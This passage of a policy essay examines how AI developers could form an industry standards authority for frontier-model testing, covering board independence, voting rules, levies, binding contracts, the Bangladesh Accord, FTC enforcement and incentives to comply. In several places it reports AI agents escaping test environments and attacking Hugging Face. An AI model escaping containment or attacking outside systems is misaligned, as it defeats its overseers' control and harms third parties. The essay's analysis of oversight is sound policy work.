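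The search for the authority's leaders shows how hard it is to find experts who are independent. According to 李, the working group has discussed candidates for the senior posts including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

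Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as almost anyone. But METR evaluates AI models and might want the authority to certify it as an auditor, while Christiano would be advising on rules that bind OpenAI. An authority that excluded everyone with ties like these would have few experts to choose from. It could instead require advisers with such ties to declare their interests and stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

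The more important safeguard is to have someone other than the member companies appoint the independent directors for fixed terms, and to give the companies no power to remove them. A government could appoint them, but governments have their own preferences. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. If a government appointed some of the directors and a scientific academy appointed the others, neither could easily fill the board with its allies.

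Voting rules can give the industry a veto even when independent directors hold a majority. On a board of nine, with five independent directors and four from the developers, the independents can adopt a rule on their own if five votes are enough. If a rule needs a two-thirds majority, which is six votes, the four developer directors can block it by voting together. The two-thirds requirement would have this effect even if the founders sincerely defended it as a way to build consensus.

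If the authority published every vote with the directors' reasons, outsiders could see whether the independent directors ever outvote the companies. To let outsiders see how technical staff, who may be on loan from the companies, drafted each rule, the authority would also need to publish its drafts and the comments on them, while keeping the test questions secret. A model's developer should not vote on whether the model passes, and neither should the developer's rivals, who stand to gain from a delay.

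Members could also use funding to pressure the authority. If they decide each year how much to contribute, a company whose model has just failed a test can threaten to pay less. With three members paying equal shares, any one of them could withdraw a third of the budget. A levy set by a formula for several years ahead would remove most of this leverage, because each member would owe its share whatever the testers found. Anthropic suggests something similar for outside evaluators, who could be paid from a common industry fund instead of by the company they examine. Even then, a levy based on revenue would make the member with the most revenue the largest funder, and the authority might hesitate to provoke it into leaving. The authority would also need a great deal of computing power, and if it rented that from Google's cloud business, it would depend on Google for computing as well as funding.

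The definition of a frontier model determines whom the rules bind. Hassabis would define it by benchmarks that the standards body chooses. Anthropic would mainly go by size. Its rules would apply to a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train a model, and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only Hassabis's rules would cover a small laboratory that crosses the computing threshold, earns $100 million, spends $400 million on research and produces a model as capable as the best. Size is easier to check, since an inspector can look at accounts and computing bills. But Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

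Companies that control the definition could choose benchmarks that favour them, such as ones on which their cheaper models score just below the threshold or a particular rival's models score above it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. For now, the planned authority has the opposite problem of excluding rivals. According to 李, its first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although its standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. Anthropic's proposal to have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from academics and civil society, would take the decision away from the companies. A private authority could partly achieve this by letting only its independent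 directors vote on coverage.

The tests would also need frequent revision. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter at first, and dropping any that are outdated or "saturated", meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. Dropping saturated tests is sensible for most benchmarks, but when a model saturates a test of how well it can help to design a pathogen, the score is a warning, and the safeguards attached to that test should stay in place after the test is dropped.

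Frequent revision favours the companies, because each of them can afford staff to follow every technical change and few outsiders can. The authority could let its staff tighten a test or replace a leaked one immediately, but require a published proposal, time for comments and the approval of most of the independent directors to loosen one. Government approval of every change would be a stronger check, but it could make the authority nearly as slow as an ordinary agency, and speed is one of the main arguments for having the authority.

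### Whether to start with a voluntary body

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is now scientific director of the safety research organisation LawZero, accepts that there is a pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews. But Kahn quotes him as wanting "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and he also wants independent audits of whether companies have met the standards. Hassabis writes in his essay that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests have been shown to work, but he doesn't say who would decide this, which a roadmap would need to settle. Companies that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it for years by pointing to faults in the tests, some of them real.

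Setting a date in advance would help. For example, the tests might become compulsory after eighteen months unless the supervising agency publicly explained why they were not ready. The private plan from September has no such agency. Its founders could make the tests compulsory for one another by contract, but they would need a government to extend the requirement to everyone else.

Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner argues that it would necessarily produce conflicts of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group ARI, agrees that developers' expertise should inform the rules but insists that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them", and that a government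 must have the final word. Henein and Levy were responding to the July proposal, which included federal supervision, so their objections apply with more force to a body without it. Nadella and Sacks were also responding to the July proposal when they praised it, so the companies can't count their praise as support for the plan reported in September.

Supporters reply that nothing better is available. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model for AI, but he thinks a body like it may be the closest thing to regulation the United States gets under the current administration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and sees outside testing as a way to develop standards that can feed into policy, according to Axios. The lack of a better option is a good argument against waiting for Congress, but it does not justify a badly designed authority, because the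 companies can adopt an independent majority, a fixed levy and published votes without help from Congress or the White House.

According to 李, a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation. If the new authority, like the Forum, turns out to have no inspectors or penalties, it will be hard to dismiss the suspicion that it was created for this reason.

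## How a promise between competitors becomes legally binding

The planned authority's founders could give it inspectors and penalties without a new law, because companies can bind themselves by contract. In English and American law, a promise generally becomes enforceable when the other side gives something in return for it. Two developers can each promise to test their models in exchange for the other's promise to do the same. They must also intend to be legally bound, and their terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether either has broken them. The joint pledges of 2023 to 2026 probably fail at least one of these requirements.

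Even a valid contract does little unless someone has both the right and a reason to sue. The court must also be able to order something the company would rather avoid, and to do so before the company can leave the agreement.

### The legal forms

A standards authority could be a non-profit membership corporation. Each developer that joins accepts the corporation's bylaws and rulebook, which American courts generally treat as a contract between the corporation and its members. The corporation can sue a member that refuses to open its records or pay a fine. It can also suspend the member under its own rules, leaving the member to challenge the suspension in court. Judges tend not to overturn such decisions if the corporation followed its rules and gave the member a fair hearing. But the corporation's board decides whether to act, and some directors may be sympathetic to the member.

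Members can also leave easily. California's law on non-profit mutual benefit corporations, for example, lets a member resign at any time, although it must still meet any obligations it had when it left. A developer could resign and release an untested model the next day. To prevent this, the members would need to sign a separate contract that keeps their testing duties in force for some time after they resign.

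A contract among several developers needs no new organisation. Any party can bring a claim against any other, and the parties would probably choose arbitration, in which privately appointed judges hear the case. Arbitration keeps trade secrets out of open court. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. Arbitrators can award damages, declare that a party broke the contract or order it to do what it promised. A party's obligations end when the contract expires, or earlier if the contract allows it to withdraw by giving notice. The main weakness is that only rivals can bring claims, and a rival may hold back because it has broken the same rule or needs the other company's goodwill.

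A certification mark is a registered sign, such as the UL mark on electrical goods, that its owner lets other companies use on products that meet a standard. If a developer puts the mark on a model that does not qualify, the owner can sue for trademark infringement and ask for an injunction, damages or the developer's profits. Under US law, the owner may not make or sell the kind of product it certifies, and it may not refuse the mark to anyone whose product meets the standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not own such a mark and put it on their own models, and a separate owner could not deny it to a qualifying model from Meta. But a developer can avoid the standard by leaving the mark off, so unless customers or the law require the mark, it only obliges companies not to claim it falsely.

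Banks have used another method to change thousands of contracts at once. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, many firms that had traded derivatives with it used a standard clause to end their contracts immediately, which made the collapse more disorderly. Regulators later wanted a short pause on such terminations so they could move a failing bank's contracts to a healthy company. However, a pause under one country's law might not bind a contract governed by another's. In 2014 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, published a protocol in which signatories agreed to respect these pauses.

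A firm adheres to the protocol by sending ISDA a standard letter, which amends its existing contracts with every other firm that has sent one. Eighteen large banks were the first to adhere, using 18 letters instead of the 153 separate agreements needed to cover every pair. ISDA does not enforce the amended contracts. If a bank ignores the pause, the other party can sue for damages or ask a court to treat the termination as invalid. ISDA's protocols commonly let a firm withdraw for future contracts but not undo amendments it has already accepted.

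AI developers could also adopt a testing standard by letter, one at a time. But they have few existing contracts with one another to amend, so the letters would have to create new duties. The banks' experience also suggests that letters alone may not persuade reluctant firms to join. Many investment managers would not sign up voluntarily because they thought they had no right to give up their clients' protections. The pauses spread much further after American regulators adopted rules in 2017 that in effect stopped the largest banks from trading with firms that had not accepted the pauses.

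Developers can also write safety duties into their own charters. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A court could order the directors to change course, but it would give them wide discretion. Shareholders can also vote to remove the duty. xAI incorporated as a Nevada benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024.

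A common trustee would make the duty harder to remove. Each developer would issue one special share to the same trustee and would then need the trustee's consent to weaken its safety duties or accept a takeover. The trustee could also ask a court to stop a release that broke the charter. Similarly, a separate company holds a single "founders share" in Thomson Reuters to protect the independence of its journalism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares that let it elect directors, but as Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. A common trustee would need much stronger protection, and its influence over rival companies would raise questions under competition law.

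### Why a valid contract may be hard to enforce

Suppose a developer breaks its contract by releasing a model that no auditor has tested, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A rival that sued for damages would have to prove its own loss, which would not include the harm to the hospital. The rival may have lost customers while testing its own model, but it would struggle to show how many. The court might well find that the developer broke the contract but award only a token sum.

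The developers could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach. But American courts consider whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be difficult to prove, and they refuse to enforce a penalty. A court could therefore refuse to enforce a payment of $1 billion if the developers chose that sum because a smaller one would not deter a large company.

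English law has been more permissive since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court began asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. It upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had not shown that it lost £85. Developers could argue that each of them has a legitimate interest in everyone testing, so their choice of governing law might decide whether the clause is enforceable. Courts may also be more willing to enforce fines in a membership body's rulebook, because they often uphold reasonable fines that members agreed to when they joined.

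An order to withdraw the model would usually do more good than money if it came quickly. It would do little good if the developer had already let people download the model's weights.

The hospital could sue under the contract only if the developers had intended to give it that right. Companies often exclude such rights, and developers would have good reason to do so here. If everyone harmed by a model could sue, developers would face so much potential liability that few would sign. As a compromise, the developers could make a few outside organisations parties to the contract, with the power to demand that the developers perform it but no right to collect damages for themselves.

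Directors' duties to shareholders need not prevent a company from signing. Boards often accept limits on what their companies can do, and directors could reasonably decide that a common testing rule protects the company's long-term value. But if keeping the promise would cost more than the damages for breaking it, public investors may ask why the company doesn't just pay the damages. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, so its directors now answer to such investors. Boards sometimes ask for a clause that lets them abandon a contract if their duties to shareholders require it. In a safety contract, that clause would release the company when the promise became expensive to keep.

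A duty that binds only the company that signed may not bind its new parent after a sale, or a sister company that receives a copy of its model. Either could be another way to avoid the obligations, so the contract has to cover affiliates and require any buyer to sign before a sale goes through.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have made a binding safety agreement that deals with several of these problems. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, which contained garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Labour groups had spent years trying to persuade brands to sign a safety agreement. Gap helped write an earlier one but was unwilling to sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign.

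Three weeks after the collapse, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of brands had risen to 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The brands did not own the factories, but they could influence them through their orders. Each brand promised to make its suppliers accept inspections and complete the repairs the inspector required by fixed dates. It had to warn any supplier that refused, and eventually stop buying from it. In return, the brand had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable or help in another way, such as with a loan. It also promised to keep up its orders from its main suppliers for two years if this was commercially viable. Without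 this promise, a factory might have paid for a sprinkler system and then lost the customer that had demanded it.

The duties were strictest at the factories where a brand did the most business. The group of factories making at least 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output received inspections, repairs and safety training. Other major or long-term suppliers received inspections and repairs, and the two groups together had to account for at least 65% of output. The remaining factories received only a limited first inspection, unless it found a high risk.

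A committee chose the chief inspector. It had equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The inspector could not work for a brand, a union or a factory, and the committee could interfere only on clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks. Each brand paid for the programme in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

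Enforcement depended most on the unions being parties to the contract. They could take a complaint about a brand to the committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. They could then take it to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. A rival brand would have had little reason to start such a case, but the unions had one because they represented the people who worked in the buildings.

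The unions brought arbitrations against two brands, in July and October 2016. The brands' names are still confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor made the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records that the unions wanted the first brand to put money for repairs in escrow and give workers extra pay for hazardous conditions. They sought similar relief from the second.

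The committee had failed to agree on either complaint. All three brand representatives rejected one of them, while all three union representatives supported it. The two brands then argued that the committee had never made a decision, so the unions had nothing to appeal. The tribunal disagreed and allowed the claims to go ahead in September 2017. It found that the contract did not require a decision to take any particular form, and that the 21-day limit suggested a fairly quick process. If the brands had won, brand representatives could have blocked any future arbitration by voting together.

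*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2020), by Levine, who was the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast, describes other gaps in the arbitration clause. The clause did not specify who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, the arbitration's legal seat, which institution would run it or which country's law governed the contract. The parties agreed on most of these points, but the brands wanted Bangladeshi law and the unions wanted Dutch law, and they settled the cases before the tribunal had to choose. Even with this cooperation, the tribunal was not formally in place until February 2017, almost seven months after the first claim, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017). A less cooperative brand could have caused a much longer delay. The signatories of the 2018 version filled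 these gaps.

One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to the unions' law firm, Covington (2018). The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, the unions announced in IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund that supports workers. The repair money was at most about $13,000 per factory, which probably covered only a small part of any major building work. It also came late, since the Accord had only four months left.

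The case put pressure on the brand. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and each still had at least one high-risk hazard. Over the next year, one factory increased its share of completed repairs from about half to more than 90%, but many others remained near 50%.

By January 2018, the programme's inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 hazards. Factories had fixed 83% of the hazards found in the first round. These are the unions' figures, but outsiders could check them against the published inspection reports. It's hard to know how many of the repairs were due to the threat of arbitration. The two cases involved only a few hundred factories, and a supplier already had good reason to make repairs if it expected to lose customers otherwise.

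Arbitration was too expensive to use often, even though the unions' lawyers worked without charge. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of one of the federations, called the process "too expensive and onerous" (UNI Global Union, 2024). The federations have since written simpler arbitration rules for labour disputes.

Renewal has been another weak point, because a brand can leave by not signing the next agreement. According to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*, four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated they would not sign the renewed Pakistan agreement, which took effect in January 2026. The international agreement of November 2023 renews automatically every three years, Just Style reports, so the unions at least don't have to renegotiate it each time. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed it, according to International Accord's *Statement*.

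AI developers would find parts of this arrangement hard to copy. Brands could leave much of the work to their suppliers, but a developer would have to open its own laboratory to inspectors and delay its own products. The unions also had members, staff and a clear reason to sue. No existing organisation represents everyone an AI agent might harm, so the developers would have to choose one or more public-interest groups to take the unions' place. They would also have to pay for the groups' lawyers without making the groups dependent on them.

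### When a public promise is enough

A company can also face a legal claim over a promise it made to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a developer advertised that an outside auditor tested all its models, and then released one untested, the FTC could show that the statement was false. It would have a much weaker case against a developer that had said only that it took safety seriously.

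The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but state attorneys general have powers like the FTC's under their own laws, and a competitor can sue if false advertising loses it business. A company can avoid liability for deception by openly withdrawing its promise before it changes its conduct. Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its pledge to pause would therefore be difficult to attack as deceptive, even if it disappointed people who had relied on the pledge.

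The Cato Institute argues that publishing the White House accord gives the FTC a way to enforce it. This is plausible for definite statements. If a signatory falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC would have a good case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Cato also asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, which the accord leaves open.

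The FTC's inquiry into AI developers will show how far the agency wants to take this. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. In October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Those materials would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

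On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of 4 November the agency had announced no legal action against either company. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. According to AI Central, he has described the developers' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors. He may be keen to catch the companies breaking their promises but not care much whether the promises make AI safer.

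California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

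The suit also claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Unlike the deception claim, the nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything. If the deception claim succeeds, other developers' lawyers may advise them to make vaguer promises. A shared safety body could prevent that by requiring every member to publish the same specific statement each year, signed by its chief executive. A false statement would then break the contract, and the FTC or a state could also bring a case over it.

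### Turning a pledge into a clause

"We will test before release" is nearly useless as a contract term, because a developer could run one test on the morning of the release, ignore the result and truthfully claim to have kept its promise. To make the promise enforceable, the developers would have to agree on what each part of it means.

**"We"** should include the developer's parent company, its subsidiaries and anyone who buys the model. The draft could read: "The Developer shall not transfer a Covered Model to any person who has not accepted this clause in writing." In one of the Bangladesh cases, the committee members who investigated the complaint agreed that the brand was responsible for the acts of a former subsidiary.

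The pledge does not specify which models it covers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on development based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its perplexity over *N* pieces is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. A contract could cover every model below a stated perplexity, but it would have to specify a secret text that no developer had trained on, and a common unit of length, because models divide text into pieces differently. Since a specialised model might predict ordinary text badly and still be dangerous, the contract should also cover any model that exceeds a stated score on tests of hacking or biology.

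A promise to "test" needs a list of tests, a limit for each result and someone other than the developer to run the tests. The contract could say, "The Auditor appointed by the Body shall carry out every test in Schedule 1." The developer must also promise to act on the results, because otherwise it could release a model that had failed every test. A second clause could say, "The Developer shall not release the model until the Auditor has certified that every result is within the limits in Schedule 1."

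**"Before"** could become "at least 30 days after the Auditor confirms that it has full access to the final version". The 30 days should not start when the developer emails an offer of access, because a working account might take another three weeks. The auditor also needs a deadline, and if it misses that deadline, an arbitrator should set a new one, so that neither side gains from delay.

**"Release"** should mean more than a public launch, because many of the agents that escaped in 2026 were still in testing. The draft could define it as "any sale, publication or use, including internal use, in which the model can reach systems outside the Developer's control". An escape from a test environment would then break the contract even if the developer did not intend it. Developers may think this too strict, but a duty to take only reasonable care would lead to a long argument about what was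 reasonable.

The clause also has to define who can bring a claim and what remedies are available. The shared body, any other member and a named public-interest group could each have the right to go to arbitration. The contract should name the governing law, the seat of arbitration, the arbitral institution and whoever appoints the arbitrators, since the Bangladesh signatories had to settle most of these after their dispute began. An emergency arbitrator could have five days to decide whether the developer must delay or withdraw the model, though courts in some countries may not enforce such an interim order.

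The developers could set the agreed payment at the revenue the model earned before it passed its tests. This is easier to defend than a round number because it bears some relation to what the other members lost by waiting. The payment would still need a minimum, since a developer may give a model away, and the minimum would need a similar justification.

Finally, a member should have to give a year's notice to leave, and the clause should continue to apply to any model whose training began before the notice period ended. A developer that resigned because its model failed a test would still have to keep that model off the market until it passed.

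## Why a developer would join, comply and stay

Even a well-drafted contract binds only the companies that sign it, and no court can make a developer sign. A developer that has signed will sometimes stand to gain from breaking the rules. To get developers to join and comply, a shared safety body has to offer them something they would not want to lose.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a member is thinking of releasing a model without the required tests. Let *g* be its gain from the breach, *p* the chance that the body detects it, *S* the sanction, and *V* the value of remaining a member. *V* counts everything the company would lose by leaving, minus what it would save by no longer following the rules. If the body fines and expels every member it catches, the company can expect the breach to cost *p*(*S* + *V*). A company that cares only about money will comply if

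*g* ≤ *p*(*S* + *V*)

An example with invented numbers shows how much compliance depends on *V*. Suppose an early release is worth $2 billion, the fine (*S*) is $0.5 billion, and the body has a 30% chance of detecting the breach. Then *S* + *V* must be at least 2 ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 billion, so membership (*V*) must be worth about $6.2 billion. If the chance of detection rises to 90%, membership needs to be worth only about $1.7 billion.

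| Chance of detection | *V* needed with a fine of $0.5 billion | *V* needed with a fine of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 60% | $2.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 90% | $1.7 billion | $0.2 billion |

With the smaller fine, tripling the chance of detection lowers the necessary *V* by about $4.4 billion. Quadrupling the fine lowers it by only $1.5 billion, and a court might refuse to enforce a fine that large.

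A company needs much less incentive to join than to comply. It will join whenever *V* is above zero, so a company that values membership at $1 billion will join. With the smaller fine, it will also break the rules, even if the body detects 90% of breaches. A body could therefore have many members and still be unable to rely on them to comply.

The formula assumes that the body always acts on what it finds. If the body detects 90% of breaches but its board punishes only a third of those, the company again faces only a 30% risk of punishment. The formula also assumes that the body can collect the fine, but a company that has lost its membership may refuse to pay. To guard against this, each member could deposit the amount of the largest fine with a third party when it joins.

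*V* also depends on how far ahead a company looks. If membership is worth a net $500 million a year and the company discounts future income by 10% a year, indefinite membership is worth $5 billion today. A company that expects the next three years to decide the race might count only those years, which are worth about $1.2 billion. The companies most convinced that AI is about to transform the world may therefore be the hardest to restrain with future benefits.

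The gain *g* isn't fixed either. A body can prevent most of it by catching a breach before the release. A strong rival outside the body increases *g*, because a member loses more customers while it waits for testing.

Some breaches don't result from a calculation. OpenAI did not decide that its agents should attack Hugging Face, though the prospect of a heavy sanction might have made it spend more on containing them. The formula also leaves out harm to other people. Skipping a test that would cost a company only $20 million could do far more damage than a breach that earns it $2 billion.

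### Membership as a club

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compare voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Members take environmental precautions and in return share a benefit that the club can withhold from non-members, mainly a good reputation. A company could take the same precautions by itself, but it would struggle to get credit for them because outsiders cannot see most of what goes on inside a factory.

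The two political scientists studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To get a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, carry out a plan to improve them, make particular staff responsible and have a way to correct problems. Setting up the system and paying an outside auditor to check it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

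The study covered 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. It measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of air pollution rules. Well-run facilities might be more likely to join, so a simple comparison could mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated each facility's likelihood of joining from its past violations, emissions, inspections, size and neighbourhood. They then estimated the certificate's effect, adjusting for that likelihood and for past violations.

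They found that certified facilities spent about 7 percentage points less time in violation than they would have without the certificate, or about 25 fewer days a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 52 days. The researchers also did not know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so those programmes may explain part of the reduction. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, concludes that members on average pollute less and comply better, but that the value of the standard's reputation varies with the political and economic setting.

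ISO 14001 required annual audits but seems to have had no way to punish members that fell short. In the formula, *S* was close to zero, so compliance had to depend on *p* and *V*. This is encouraging for a body that cannot agree on fines. But the environmental rules that certified facilities broke less often were government rules, enforced by government inspectors. Facilities that received more inspections were also more likely to join, perhaps because they wanted to impress the regulators. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still work if the mandatory rules were weaker. AI developers in the United States have far fewer mandatory safety rules, so the study offers only limited support for an authority without government oversight. A frontier developer could also gain far more from a breach than a factory saves by neglecting its paperwork.

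### What could make membership valuable

Only benefits that outsiders do not receive can make membership more valuable and so raise *V*. A safer industry may be the main purpose of a shared safety body, but it does not raise *V*, because outsiders share in it. For example, if the public trusts AI more because three companies test carefully, the other companies benefit too.

Customers can provide such a benefit by insisting on membership. Potoski and Prakash report that Ford required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy AI from non-members, which would matter a lot to a developer that sells mainly to businesses, but less to one that earns its money from advertising. Ordinary consumers may not help much. The researchers interviewed the managers of three certified plants, and only one thought that the certificate sent consumers a signal.

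Governments are large customers too, and they could award public contracts only to members. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. If even half of them adopted a common purchasing rule, it would probably be worth more to developers than a badge. However, a new government could cancel the rule, so companies might not count on it for long.

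Insurers could charge members less, much as nuclear insurers tie premiums to plants' safety ratings. But insurers have few past losses on which to base the discount, and the largest developers may be rich enough to cover all but the worst accidents themselves.

Cloud suppliers could rent computing power only to members, if competition law allowed it. A small developer would have little choice but to join. A company with its own data centres could ignore the requirement, so the pressure would be weakest on some of the companies whose membership matters most.

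Legal protection might appeal to every developer. A legislature could, for example, presume that a member that passed its audits had taken reasonable care, which would help the company if someone sued it over an accident. The ISO study gives some reason for caution. About 25 American states protected companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations they found in their own audits, but facilities in those states were not noticeably more likely to join ISO 14001, and they spent about 6 percentage points more time in violation. Potoski and Prakash warn that they cannot tell from their data whether the laws caused this. A legislature could reduce the risk of more violations by withdrawing the protection from any company that hid a problem or broke the body's rules.

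A shared reputation is harder to manage. A scandal at one member damages the others, so members have reason to watch one another but also to keep quiet about what they see. Membership also does less for a company's reputation as more companies join, because it no longer sets the company apart. For the sake of safety, the body needs every frontier developer to join, but the last few would gain the least reputation from joining. Public contracts and cheaper insurance would keep more of their value as membership grew.

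### Why agreements often stay small

Developers that don't join benefit from their rivals' caution without having to be cautious themselves, which economists call free riding. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, separates free riding from compliance. He assumes that countries keep every treaty they sign and asks how many will sign.

One of his examples has five identical countries, but they could just as well be developers deciding whether to wait for safety tests. A developer that waits gives up 4, and its waiting benefits each of the five, including itself, by 3. A developer that waits alone therefore loses 1. If all five wait, each gives up 4 and receives 15, for a net gain of 11.

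Even so, only two of them will sign an agreement to wait. The two members each get 6 − 4 = 2, while the three outsiders each get 6 without waiting. An outsider that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 6, so it stays out. Neither member will leave, because the other would then stop waiting too and both would get nothing.

Barrett argues that the five developers could not prevent free riding by agreeing that everyone will stop waiting if anyone leaves, because nobody should believe the threat. If one developer left, the other four would still get 12 − 4 = 8 each by waiting, and nothing if they stopped. They would keep waiting, and the developer that left would get 12, more than the 11 it had as a member.

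In general, let *c* be the cost of cooperating and *d* the benefit that each cooperating member brings to every member. The number that sign is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*d*. Here *c*/*d* is 4/3, so two sign. If *d* were 1 instead of 3, *c*/*d* would be 4 and all five would sign, because four would gain nothing by cooperating without the fifth. But each would then gain only 1, compared with the 11 each would gain if all five cooperated when *d* is 3. In this model, therefore, everyone signs only when full membership brings little benefit.

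VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes environmental agreements as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", which summarises an earlier version of the finding. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involves just four countries, as an example of a successful agreement.

The AI agreements of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating binding terms with each other, while the Paris call attracted ten companies, six governments and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). This doesn't prove that Barrett's mechanism explains the difference,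 since a text that has to satisfy six governments may be vague for other reasons.

His result also applies less strictly to companies than to countries. Barrett points out that companies can write contracts that courts will enforce, provided their cooperation is legal. Such a contract can stop members from leaving whenever it suits them, though it cannot make an outsider sign. The countries in his model are also identical, while only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. An agreement among three or four of them might cover much of the danger.

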